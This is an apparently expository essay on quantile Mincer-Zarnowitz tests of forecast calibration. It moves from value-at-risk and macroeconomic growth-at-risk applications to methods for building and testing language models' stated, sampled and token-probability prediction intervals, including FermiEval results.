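The test assumes that the test period is short relative to the estimation period, so that errors in the model's parameters don't matter. That assumption looks doubtful here because the two periods were almost equally long. Fosten and colleagues also estimated the model on only the latest 1,500 or 750 days. With a window of fixed length, the examiner can treat parameter errors as part of the forecasting method, so the assumption is no longer needed. The test still rejected the model's forecasts, with statistics of 13,397 and 11,583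 and p-values of 0.00 in both cases. It also rejected them when the Covid-19 period was left out, and when the model was replaced with GJR-GARCH, a variant in which losses can raise volatility more than gains do.

### Reading the contributions

The statistic is the sum of contributions from each combination of quantile and horizon. The October 2023 version reports these contributions and the p-values from testing each combination separately, shown here in brackets.

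| Days ahead | 1% quantile | 2.5% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 427 (0.000) | 81 (0.092) | 39 (0.294) |
| 2 | 439 (0.000) | 196 (0.011) | 50 (0.161) |
| 3 | 673 (0.008) | 266 (0.011) | 128 (0.131) |
| 4 | 592 (0.002) | 266 (0.023) | 100 (0.176) |
| 5 | 550 (0.005) | 431 (0.001) | 142 (0.141) |
| 6 | 554 (0.010) | 432 (0.032) | 114 (0.236) |
| 7 | 150 (0.312) | 292 (0.073) | 231 (0.069) |
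| 8 | 259 (0.228) | 298 (0.065) | 224 (0.091) |
| 9 | 560 (0.030) | 406 (0.113) | 402 (0.029) |
| 10 | 497 (0.122) | 562 (0.044) | 474 (0.021) |
| All | 4,701 (0.013) | 3,230 (0.011) | 1,903 (0.063) |

The fitted line for the 1% quantile one day ahead has an intercept of −0.009 and a slope of 0.597. It contributes 2,625 × (0.009² + 0.403²), or about 427, and all but 0.2 of this comes from the slope. Over all thirty regressions, the intercepts contribute about 4 of the 9,834, because Fosten and colleagues measured returns as fractions. If they had used percentage points, the intercepts would have contributed about 40,000, and the 1% quantile's total would have been about six times that of the 5% quantile instead of two and a half times.

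Fosten and colleagues conclude from the contributions that the evidence of miscalibration is stronger for the more extreme quantiles and the longer horizons. The p-values support the claim about quantiles better than the claim about horizons. The evidence is weakest for the 5% quantile, but about equal for the 1% and 2.5% quantiles. The total contribution rises from 548 one day ahead to 1,534 ten days ahead, but the p-values are similar, at 0.006 and 0.010. The longer horizons may contribute more partly because their estimates are noisier. Ten days ahead, the 1% quantile contributes slightly more than the 5% quantile, but its p-value is 0.122, compared with 0.021 for the 5% quantile.

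### Slopes below 1

All thirty slopes are below 1, ranging from 0.49 to 0.88, and all thirty intercepts are negative. For the 1% quantile one day ahead, the fitted line in percentage points is

estimated true quantile = −0.9 + 0.597 × stated quantile.

The two quantiles are equal at about −2.2%. On a calm day, when the model's quantile is −1.5%, the line gives −1.8%, so the forecast understates the risk. On a turbulent day, when the model's quantile is −6%, the line gives −4.5%, so the forecast overstates it. A bank that relied on these forecasts would hold too little capital against losses in quiet markets and more than it needed in a crisis.

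For the 5% quantile, the slope falls from 0.88 one day ahead to 0.58 ten days ahead. This would fit a model whose volatility forecasts return to normal too slowly, much like those of the simulated forecaster who used a coefficient of 0.8 when the true one was 0.6.

The exact slopes are uncertain, especially for the 1% quantile, because only about 26 of the 2,625 returns should fall below a correct forecast of it. In the journal version, the contribution of the 1% quantile one day ahead is 222 instead of 427, which implies a slope of about 0.71. All the slopes are below 1 in both versions, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size. However, the thirty regressions use the same returns, so their results are far from independent.

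### Comparison with older tests

People who test value-at-risk forecasts usually take one quantile and one horizon, typically one day, and look at the exceedances, the days on which the return falls below the forecast. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023) see good reason for tests based on coverage, because a regulator or policymaker usually fixes the probability in advance and the forecast is supposed to match it. One such test, Peter Christoffersen's from 1998, checks whether exceedances occur at the right rate and whether an exceedance today makes one tomorrow more or less likely.

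Engle and Manganelli (1999), in *CAViaR*, set a stricter criterion, under which the chance of an exceedance should not depend on any past information. Their test regresses exceedances on variables known beforehand. Fosten and colleagues used only the forecast itself as the regressor, which makes the test closely related to the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression. The p-values for one-day-ahead forecasts were as follows.

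| Quantile | Christoffersen | Engle-Manganelli | Mincer-Zarnowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2.5% | 0.609 | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| 5% | 0.651 | 0.455 | 0.294 |

All three tests reject the 1% quantile at 5% significance, and none rejects the other two. But Christoffersen's test gives much weaker evidence against the 1% and 2.5% quantiles than the other two tests do. It checks the overall rate of exceedances, in which too many on calm days and too few on turbulent days can cancel out. It also checks whether exceedances follow one another, but this doesn't help much because they are rare and few occur on consecutive days.

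A bank that tested only its one-day-ahead 5% quantile would have passed all three tests, although the joint test rejects the model. In the table of contributions, half of the thirty separate Mincer-Zarnowitz tests reject at 5% significance, so the result would depend on which combination the examiner chose to test or report. Running all thirty tests and counting any rejection as failure would produce too many false alarms.

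Correcting for the number of tests would remove this second problem. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by thirty and rejects if any p-value is below 0.0017. The p-values for the 1% quantile one and two days ahead are below this threshold, because none of the 1,000 resamples produced a statistic as large as the real one. So on these data, thirty separate tests with this correction would have led to the same conclusion as the joint test.

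### Forecasts of prices, output and employment

The second application follows research on "growth at risk", which forecasts the low quantiles of economic growth. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone popularized the approach in 2019 by relating these quantiles to financial conditions, such as the ease of borrowing. Researchers had since extended it to inflation and employment, but Fosten and colleagues found that none of these papers had tested whether the forecasts were optimal in this sense.

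The macroeconomic forecasts are for the monthly growth rates of four series: the consumer price index, industrial production, nonfarm employment, and the core price index for personal consumption expenditures, which excludes food and energy and differs from the consumer price index in other ways too. They cover the 10%, 25% and 50% quantiles at horizons of one to twelve months. Each forecast is a linear function of the latest growth rate and an index of financial conditions from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, with coefficients estimated by a separate quantile regression for each quantile and horizon. The data run from 1984 to 2019. The first 216 months were used only for estimation, and the remaining 216 were the test cases. The bootstrap used blocks of four months.

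| Series | Statistic | Critical value (5%) | p-value | Augmented p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38,264 | 45,259 | 0.067 | – |
| Consumer prices | 18,270 | 32,453 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Industrial production | 4,258 | 11,225 | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| Employment | 872 | 2,060 | 0.308 | 0.350 |
| Core consumer prices | 14,865 | 2,792 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The joint test of all four series rejects autocalibration at the 10% significance level but not at 5%. When each series is tested alone, the forecasts of core prices clearly fail, the forecasts of consumer prices are borderline, and the other two pass. Fosten and colleagues conclude that the approach works better for output and employment than for prices.

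The joint result is surprisingly weak compared with the result for core prices, probably because the consumer price regressions are noisy. The critical value for consumer prices is nearly twelve times that for core prices, so chance alone could add more to the joint statistic than core prices do. The joint test can therefore miss a clear failure in one series when another is noisy. Four separate tests with a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.0125, would have easily rejected the joint null hypothesis.

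A core price forecast unrelated to the outcome would have a slope of 0 and contribute 216, plus a little for the intercept. Beyond one month ahead, 32 of the 33 contributions exceed 216, most by a wide margin, so the slopes were probably either negative, meaning that higher forecasts went with lower inflation, or above 2, meaning that the true quantile moved more than twice as much as the forecast. This may be because core inflation fell during the estimation period and was fairly steady afterwards. A model fitted to the earlier years would link high inflation now to high inflation a year later, a relationship that was much weaker in the later years. Such a shift would also make the test's assumption of stationarity less plausible.

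Fosten and colleagues describe calibration as poorer at the most extreme quantile. That fits core prices, where the 10% quantile contributes 7,192, the 25% quantile 4,239 and the median 3,433. For consumer prices, however, the 25% quantile contributes more than the 10% quantile (7,803 against 6,919), and for industrial production the median contributes the most.

The augmented test added the other three series to each series' regressions, and the outcomes hardly changed. Fosten and colleagues infer that adding inflation variables would not improve the forecasts of output and employment. This conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because 216 months may be too few to detect a modest improvement. The augmented test also has 180 coefficients for each series instead of 72, and the extra coefficients add noise to the statistic along with any signal.

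### Features of the data

Both applications used long records, which were necessary for testing the tails because few outcomes fall there. About 22 of 216 monthly outcomes should fall below a correct 10% quantile, and about 26 of 2,625 daily outcomes should fall below a correct 1% quantile. With 50 cases, only about five outcomes should fall below a correct 10% quantile, too few to fit a line with any confidence.

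The records also had a natural order, without which an examiner could not form meaningful blocks of neighbouring cases for the bootstrap.

Each regression dealt with one quantity in one unit, so an intercept of −0.9 percentage points meant the same thing on every day of the stock-market record. When Fosten and colleagues tested four economic series together, they still fitted separate lines to each, so no line had to fit both monthly inflation and monthly job growth.

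The outcomes were effectively continuous, since returns and growth rates rarely repeat exactly or pile up on one value. Fosten and colleagues also used growth rates instead of the price index itself, which rises over the decades, so its distribution changes. Each record came from a single forecaster, an equation that stayed the same while its estimated coefficients changed as new data arrived.

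## Turning a language model's answers into regression data

A language model has no list of past forecasts to test, so an examiner has to build the data by choosing questions, wording the prompt, reading quantiles off the answers and matching them to outcomes. Mistakes in any of these steps can look like miscalibration.

### Asking for named quantiles

A 90% interval can have unequal probabilities below and above it. Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. It has a 90% chance of lying between 0 and 2.30 hours, and also a 90% chance of lying between 0.05 and 3.00 hours. Only the second interval leaves 5% on each side. A model that gives the first interval is correct, but an examiner who treats 2.30 as the 95% quantile will find that waiting times exceed it 10% of the time instead of 5%.

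*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) prompts models for a best estimate and the lower and upper bounds of a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian term for a range that contains the unknown number with 95% probability. These answers are enough to measure coverage, but not to test each bound.

Naming the quantiles in the prompt removes the ambiguity about how much probability lies in each tail. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns. They asked for one value that the next month's return had a 10% chance of falling below and another that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The range between the two should contain 80% of returns, but it contained about 69%. About 19% of returns were above the upper value and 11% were below the lower one, so most of the error was in the upper bound.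 If the prompt had asked only for an 80% interval, we couldn't tell whether the uneven misses were a mistake or a legitimate choice of tails.

*OpenEstimate* (2025) goes further by prompting the model for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles and explaining the outer ones in words. For example, the prompt defines the 5th percentile as the value that the true value has only a 5 percent chance of falling below. The examiner can run a separate regression for each percentile.

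Asking for all the quantiles in one answer is safer than asking for them separately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) put related questions to models in separate chats and collected contradictions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. Its 40% quantile was therefore 70 and its 20% quantile was 75, but no probability distribution has a 20% quantile above its 40% quantile. A single answer makes this kind of crossing less likely but does not rule it out, so the examiner should check every row and decide in advance how to handle crossed quantiles. One option is to sort them, but the test then applies to the sorted quantiles and not to what the model wrote.

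Some answers contain no usable numbers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* marks these as invalid and reports that most were requests for clarification or more information, which it considers appropriate when the model has little confidence. But models may decline the hardest questions most often, which would leave an easier set of questions in the regression. The examiner should report how many answers were invalid, and compare two models only on questions that both answered.

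### Building the record

The model and the prompt together make up the forecaster, so both have to stay fixed. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for every request and sent each one in a fresh session, so that earlier conversations could not influence the answers. They warn that a researcher's personal account may give different results, because chatbots adapt to their users.

The name of a model may not be enough to identify it. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) also used GPT-4o with the same wording, but on 9,959 combinations of stock and month rather than 500. The model's 80% intervals contained 77% of returns in that version and 69% in the later one. The choice of stocks and months probably doesn't explain the difference, because intervals built from each stock's historical percentiles performed about equally well in both samples (79% and 78%).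 OpenAI may have updated the model between the two runs, which a record of the exact version would show.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the confidence models state is sensitive to how the prompt is phrased. An examiner who tries several prompts should therefore choose among them on a separate set of questions, because the prompt that scores best on the test questions may do so partly by luck.

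The model's answers must also not draw on outcomes in its training data. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked ChatGPT for forecasts of American inflation. When prompts placed it at past dates, its forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. A model's training data may include past inflation, and telling the model to ignore later events does not remove that information. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out the companies' names. In a related task, ranking stocks, they also found similar behaviour in periods before and after the model's training data ended.

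With these precautions, the examiner can record one row per question.

| Column | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Question | Reveals duplicates and near-duplicates |
| Model version, settings and prompt | Defines the forecaster |
| Dates of the answer and the outcome | Show whether the model could have known the outcome, and put the rows in order |
| Unit | Prevents one line from having to fit both percentages and populations |
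| Stated quantiles | Explanatory variables, one for each regression |
| Outcome | Dependent variable |
| Group | Keeps related questions together in the bootstrap |

Asking each of 50 questions ten times produces 500 answers but only 50 outcomes. Treating the answers as 500 rows would make the coefficients look far more precise than they are. The examiner can use one answer per question or combine each question's ten answers into one forecast, for instance by taking the median of each stated quantile.

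Related questions cause a milder version of the same problem. The 500 rows in the later stock-return experiment come from 50 months, with ten stocks in each. A market crash would push all ten returns below their lower bounds at once. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole months, and the number of independent cases may be closer to 50 than to 500. If the questions are unrelated, resampling single rows is enough.

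### What a frozen model simplifies

A language model's developer estimates its billions of parameters before the test begins, and they stay fixed throughout the test. The model therefore counts as an outside forecaster, like a participant in a survey of economists, and the requirements about estimated parameters (A6 and part of A7) do not apply. The examiner can use every available question.

The other assumptions still require a stable relation between forecasts and outcomes, stated values that vary, and outcomes that do not cluster on particular numbers. Language models often give round numbers, which fits poorly with the assumption that forecasts are continuous, but that assumption only simplifies the proof.

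The examiner reintroduces estimation by processing the answers, for example by widening all intervals according to the errors on an earlier batch of questions. If the examiner sets this adjustment once and keeps it fixed, it can count as part of the forecaster, and the test then applies to the model and the adjustment together. If the adjustment changes after every question, the forecaster also changes from one question to the next.

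### Four ways to get an interval

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for single questions into those that use only the model's text and those that need access to its internal workings. The first group includes verbalised intervals, which the model writes out when asked, and sampled intervals, which the examiner computes from the spread of repeated answers. The second includes intervals from token probabilities and from internal states. All four kinds of interval can supply the stated quantiles for the regression, but they can differ greatly for the same model and question.

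A sampled interval depends on the model's answers varying about as much as its uncertainty warrants. After being trained as assistants, models often vary their answers too little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and over 94% of calls gave the same one. On some prompts, the gap between the scores of competing tokens exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, cannot fix this. A temperature of 2 would halve a 14-nat gap, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

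Such a model could give the same estimate in each of 20 attempts, which would make its sampled 5% and 95% quantiles identical. But it might still state a sensible range when asked for one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) treats this mismatch as something to correct through further training, so that models' samples follow the distributions they state.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two approaches on predictions of how groups of people behave. For most general-purpose models, stated distributions were closer to the human data than sampled ones. The reverse was true for models built specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. These results are a reason to test verbalised and sampled intervals separately. They don't show which would do better in a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, because they concern variation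 among people, not a model's uncertainty about a single number.

An examiner can use token probabilities to find quantiles without collecting repeated answers. Suppose a model writes a two-digit percentage one digit at a time, and the first digit is 3 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.3. Numbers in the thirties make up the lowest 20% of the distribution, so the 5% quantile is one of them. To find its second digit, the examiner adds up the probabilities of the digits that could follow the 3, starting from 0, until the total reaches 0.05/0.2, or 25%.

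This is straightforward only if each digit is a separate token and the number has a fixed length. Otherwise the examiner also needs the probability that the number ends after each token. When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning may already determine the number, in which case the digit probabilities would show almost no uncertainty.

### Quantiles from internal states

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) estimated quantiles of a language model's answers before the model wrote any digits. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, a series of numbers to continue and recorded the activations in its last eight layers. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict seven quantiles of the model's answers from those activations.

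For each series, they drew 100 answers from the model and trained the probe to minimise the check loss on them. The values ranged over many orders of magnitude, so one part of the probe predicted the order of magnitude and another predicted the scaled number.

On four sets of artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's answers. Real data were harder for the probe. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 series from 31 datasets and tested three versions of it.

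| Training data | Share of the model's answers in the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Different real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

All these figures measure how well the probe predicts the model's answers, not the true values. If a model always answers between 40 and 60 and the true values are always above 100, a perfect probe's 90% intervals will cover 90% of the answers and none of the true values.

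Piskorz and colleagues compared point predictions with the actual next values. On one artificial dataset, the probe's estimate of the mean had a mean squared error of 0.0562, compared with 0.0555 for the mean of the model's own samples. The probe was about as accurate as an average of 20 to 25 samples and needed much less computation per prediction. To test the probe's quantiles for autocalibration, an examiner would have to regress the actual next values on them. A rejection could come from the model, the probe, or both.

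For most purposes, verbalised intervals are the natural choice, because they are what users see and they require no special access.

### A worked example

A simple case shows how to read the coefficients. Let each outcome be Y = μ + ε, where μ differs from question to question and ε is unpredictable standard normal noise. The correct 5% and 95% quantiles for a question are then μ − 1.645 and μ + 1.645.

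Suppose a model's intervals are based on the correct mean μ but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. Its stated 95% quantile is X = μ + 0.82, and the true quantile is μ + 1.645, or X + 0.82. The regression therefore has slope 1 and intercept 0.82 at the 95% level, and slope 1 and intercept −0.82 at the 5% level. The model's 90% intervals contain 59% of outcomes.

Now suppose that the model states the right standard deviation, 1, but does not know μ exactly. Its intervals have the centre m = μ + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 1 and independent of everything else. Let μ be normal too, with mean 0 and variance 4 across questions. A high centre is then partly due to a high μ and partly due to luck. When the model's centre is 5, the average value of μ is only 4. The ratio is the slope of the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression:

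slope = var(μ) / (var(μ) + noise variance) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Write λ for this slope, v for the noise variance, s for the standard deviation that the model states, and z for the standard normal quantile at level τ (1.645 at 95%). Given the stated centre, the outcome has mean λm and variance 1 + λv. Since m = X − zs, the true quantile given the stated one is

q_τ(Y | X) = λX + z(√(1 + λv) − λs).

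With λ = 0.8, v = 1 and s = 1, the intercept is 1.645 × (1.342 − 0.8), or 0.89, at the 95% level and −0.89 at the 5% level. The table includes these two forecasters and three others.

| Centre of the interval | Stated standard deviation | Slope | Intercepts at 5% and 95% | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 90% |
| μ | 0.5 | 1 | −0.82, 0.82 | 59% |
| μ + noise | 1 | 0.8 | −0.89, 0.89 | 76% |
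| μ + noise | 1.41 | 0.8 | −0.35, 0.35 | 90% |
| 0.8 × (μ + noise) | 1.34 | 1 | 0, 0 | 90% |

Intervals that are too narrow spread the intercepts apart, while noisy centres flatten the slopes. Intervals that are too wide shift the intercepts in the opposite direction from narrow ones. If a model centres its intervals on μ but states a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is 1, the 95% intercept is −1.645 and the 5% intercept is 1.645.

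The fourth forecaster would pass any test that only counts coverage, because its intervals are wide enough to allow for its noisy centres, and 5% of outcomes fall below them and 5% above. But when its centre is 4.5, about 14% of outcomes fall below the interval and fewer than 1% above it, and the reverse happens when its centre is −4.5. This error shows up as a slope of 0.8. The last forecaster makes the correction that this slope suggests, pulling every centre a fifth of the way towards the average, and gets the same coverage with narrower intervals.

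### Complications in reading the coefficients

Noisy centres spread the intercepts as well as flattening the slopes. The third forecaster's stated standard deviation, for example, would have been right if μ had been known, but it did not include the uncertainty about μ. So when the slope is well below 1, the size of the intercepts does not directly measure how much too narrow the intervals are.

The intercepts also depend on the average of the quantities. If μ averaged 10 instead of 0, both of the third forecaster's intercepts would rise by 0.2 × 10, to 1.11 and 2.89, but the gap between them would still be 1.78. An examiner should look at the gap before concluding that a model's answers are too low.

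The rule also assumes that stated quantiles differ mainly because the centres differ. Suppose instead that every quantity has a true centre of 0 but some are more volatile than others, and that the model always states half the correct standard deviation. Its 95% quantile is then always half the true one, so the regression has intercept 0 and slope 2. Here the narrow intervals change the slope but not the intercepts. Monthly stock returns are close to this case, because their expected values vary much less than their volatility. In the S&P 500 application, the slopes were probably below 1 because the volatility forecasts varied too much, not because the centres were noisy. A plot of the intervals' widths against their centres can show which interpretation is appropriate.

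A small set of questions may not distinguish a slope of 0.8 from a slope of 1. For the third forecaster, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error for the slope at the 95% level of about 0.09 with 200 questions and 0.18 with 50. The slope at the median is also 0.8, but its standard error with 200 questions is only 0.05, because more outcomes lie near the median than near the extremes. Asking for the median is therefore useful even if the interval is the main interest, since the median regression will often reveal noisy centres with fewer questions.

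### Noise from a small number of samples

Sampled intervals have an additional source of noise, because the examiner estimates each quantile from a limited number of answers. For n independent draws from a distribution with density f, the standard error of the sample τ-quantile is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q_τ).

At the 5% quantile of a standard normal distribution, the density is 0.103. With 20 draws, the standard error of the estimated quantile is √(0.05 × 0.95/20)/0.103, or about 0.47, nearly half the distribution's standard deviation. The standard error falls to 0.21 with 100 draws, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 450.

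With only 20 draws, the interval also depends on how the examiner defines the quantile. The lowest of 20 standard normal draws averages −1.87, the second lowest averages −1.41, and the true 5% quantile is −1.645. An interval from the lowest draw to the highest has a 19/21, or 90%, chance of containing another draw from the same distribution, while one from the second lowest to the second highest has a 17/21, or 81%, chance. Statistical packages interpolate between draws differently, so two examiners could report different coverage for the same answers.

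Suppose a model's answers follow the right distribution, N(μ, 1), for every question, and the variance of μ is again 4. If the examiner estimates the 5% quantile from 20 draws, the estimate equals the true quantile plus noise with a variance of about 0.22. Even if this noise averages zero, it lowers the slope to 4/4.22, or about 0.95, and moves the intercept to about −0.25, so with enough questions the test will reject the model.

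The rejection is correct because the intervals made from 20 draws are miscalibrated, even though the model's underlying distribution is perfect in this case. To tell whether a low slope comes from too few draws or from the model itself, the examiner can repeat the test with more draws. With 100 draws, the slope here would be 0.99. A slope that stays at 0.8 however many draws the examiner takes suggests a problem with the model.

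Verbalised intervals can also vary from one request to the next, and averaging several of them reduces that part of the noise. If all the noise in the third forecaster's centres came from this variation, averaging the intervals from ten independent requests would cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 and raise the slope from 0.8 to 0.98. Averaging would not help if the model relied on the same wrong figure every time.

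### The absence of published tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Mincer-Zarnowitz quantile test of a language model's intervals. Existing evaluations mostly measure coverage, often together with a score that rewards narrow intervals. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) does this for rough estimates of quantities, and *QuantSightBench* (2026) evaluates prediction intervals for numerical forecasts. Neither regresses the outcomes on the stated bounds.

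The 2024 version of Chen and colleagues' paper uses GPT-4o's stated 10% and 90% quantiles in regressions, but as the dependent variables. The explanatory variables are percentiles of each stock's past returns, so the regressions show how the model turned past returns into a forecast. They found, for example, that the upper forecast responded less to high past returns than the lower forecast did to low ones. They did not run a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, although it would have needed no further data.

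Fosten and colleagues provide all their tests in an R package called quantoptimR. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) fitted quantile Mincer-Zarnowitz regressions to value-at-risk forecasts at the 1% and 5% levels. To check whether a straight line was the right shape, it then plotted the residuals against the forecasts and fitted a flexible curve through them. The curve's confidence bands mostly included zero, which gave no sign that the straight line was wrong. The same plot would be useful for language models, whose errors on small and large quantities may not fall along one line.

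## Fermi questions: stated intervals at four confidence levels

FermiEval is a set of 1,000 rough-estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced it in October 2025, using questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The answer key records only the exponent of a whole power of ten, so about 10^13 pennies becomes 13. Half of the questions form a training set for fitting corrections, and the other half are for testing.

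The researchers asked for a confidence interval at a given percentage, written as two whole numbers, L and U, which stand for the range from 10^L to 10^U. They used targets of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, they also built intervals from token probabilities. They took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, rescaled them to add up to 1, and collected whole numbers, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the target. The table gives coverage and interval scores on the test questions for the first three targets.

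| Target | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, stated, after conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

At all four confidence levels, about 60% of GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals contained the correct answer. Coverage was lower at the 95% level than at the 90% level, so on at least about 20 of the 500 questions, the model's quantiles must have crossed, meaning that the 95% interval did not contain the whole 90% interval. Prompting for one level at a time makes such crossings more likely.

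Intervals built from token probabilities had much better coverage, but they scored worse at the 90% target because the penalty for their extra width outweighed the reduction in penalties for misses. Their bounds also aren't the quantiles that the regressions need. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.08 to the exponents 5, 6, 7 and 8, its 90% set is 5 to 7, with no probability below it and 8% above, while the 5% and 95% quantiles are 5 and 8.

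The three commercial models are old. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and the third, from xAI, dates from 2025. The paper's text identifies the xAI model as Grok-3-mini, but its results table lists Grok-4-fast. Across the three models, nominal 99% intervals contained 65% of the answers. Nobody appears to have published intervals from newer models on these questions. On a different task, forecasting news, *QuantSightBench* found that 90% intervals from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 contained 79% and 75% of outcomes, so newer models' intervals are probably still too narrow, but less so than before.

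*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports newer results, though only for point estimates, from 15 open-weight models on the same 500 test questions. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, got the right order of magnitude 46% of the time.

### The truncated-belief explanation

*LLMs are Overconfident* offers a theory of why coverage stays flat. In this theory, a model has inferred a distribution F for the answer, but in any one reply it perceives only a slice of F containing a share β of the probability. The slice starts at a random quantile level I between 0 and 1 − β. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution and states the slice's α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. The researchers call this a perception tunnel.

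The stated interval then contains a share β(1 − α) of F. If F is right, this is also the coverage. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5%, 62%, 64% and 65% at the four targets, so asking for more confidence would raise coverage very little. GPT-4o-mini's 63%, 59% and 64% fit this only loosely. The first figure is about two standard errors above the prediction, and the theory cannot explain the fall from 63% to 59%.

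The theory comes with a theorem. Over many replies to one question, the percentile at which the lower bound falls is

F(L) = I + αβ/2,

which is spread evenly over a range that starts at αβ/2 and has length 1 − β. The α/2 quantile of these percentiles lies a fraction α/2 of the way along the range:

αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

So the 5% quantile of many stated 5% bounds converges to the 5% quantile of F, whatever β is. The same argument works for the upper bound. Both cases require F to be continuous, the slices to be independent, and the model to calculate each slice's quantiles exactly. An examiner could use this to repair intervals without knowing any answers, but would need many requests per question, because at the 99% target only one reply in 200 should have a lower bound below the 0.5% quantile of F. The paper reports no experiment with this method.

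A simpler explanation for flat coverage is that the model may ignore the percentage and write an interval of habitual width. The two explanations predict different amounts of variation across repeated replies. Under the slice explanation, if F is a normal distribution and β = 0.65, the lower bounds of 90% intervals should range from 1.85 to 0.30 standard deviations below the centre. If best guesses are the medians of the slices, their interquartile range should be nearly two-thirds as large as the model's median error.

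Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much models' best guesses vary on realFP, another set of Fermi questions. Within groups of five replies, the typical interquartile range was 0.21 orders of magnitude, about one-ninth of the median error of 1.86. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 increased the spread to only 0.44 in the four models they tried. The models and prompt were different, so these results don't refute the theory, but they suggest that models repeat themselves more than the theory allows.

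The theorem also recovers only the model's own distribution, F, so if F is centred on the wrong power of ten, a thousand requests will reproduce the wrong centre. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a median of 91% of the error variance on realFP came from error shared by all of a model's replies to a question.

### What the joint test would add

Nobody has run Mincer-Zarnowitz regressions on the FermiEval intervals, so this is reasoning about what they could show. The published coverage implies that about 185 of 500 answers lay outside GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals, compared with the 50 expected if they were calibrated. It does not show whether those answers were above or below the intervals, or which questions they belonged to.

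Separate regressions for the lower and upper bounds would show which tail causes the shortfall. If the intervals are simply too narrow, the two intercepts should be off by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the model tends to guess too high, most of the error will be in the lower bound. But the prompt does not ask for equal tails, so a lopsided result would be ambiguous.

The slopes would show whether the shortfall is the same at small and large stated values. The point estimates give a hint about this. On realFP, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the change at around 10^6. On the FermiEval questions, this pattern was weaker in the two most accurate models. Each extra order of magnitude in the true answer lowered the typical error by 0.06 for gpt-oss-20b and by almost nothing for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 0.12 to 0.49 for the others.

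But this sorts the questions by their true answers, while autocalibration concerns the model's stated answers. Even a perfectly autocalibrated forecaster with limited information underestimates the largest quantities, because it cannot tell which ones they are. In the same study, Fortuna and Bertalanič also ran a regression that does bear on autocalibration. They fitted a line predicting the true exponent from the model's average estimate, using least absolute deviations, which is a quantile regression at the median. The slope was below 1, so high estimates tended to be too high and low ones too low.

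If the same holds for intervals, sorting the questions by stated value will show true answers falling below the lower bound mostly when the stated values are high, and above the upper bound mostly when they are low. Sorting by true answer would show the reverse.

A slope only slightly below 1 can matter here, because the exponents cover a wide range. With a slope of 0.94, when the stated quantile rises by ten orders of magnitude, the true quantile rises by only 9.4, and the difference is a factor of about four. The wide range also means that a few extreme questions could determine the slope, since FermiEval allows answers from 10^−100 to 10^100. When Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how errors changed with size, they left out the 43 of realFP's 529 questions with exponents beyond ±15. An examiner should report the regressions both with and without the extreme questions.

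### How much evidence the tails hold

The targets extend further into the tails than 500 questions can support.

| Target | Levels of the two bounds | Answers beyond each bound if calibrated | Answers outside GPT-4o-mini's intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5%, 95% | 25 | about 185 |
| 95% | 2.5%, 97.5% | 12.5 | about 205 |
| 99% | 0.5%, 99.5% | 2.5 | about 180 |
| 99.8% | 0.1%, 99.9% | 0.5 | – |

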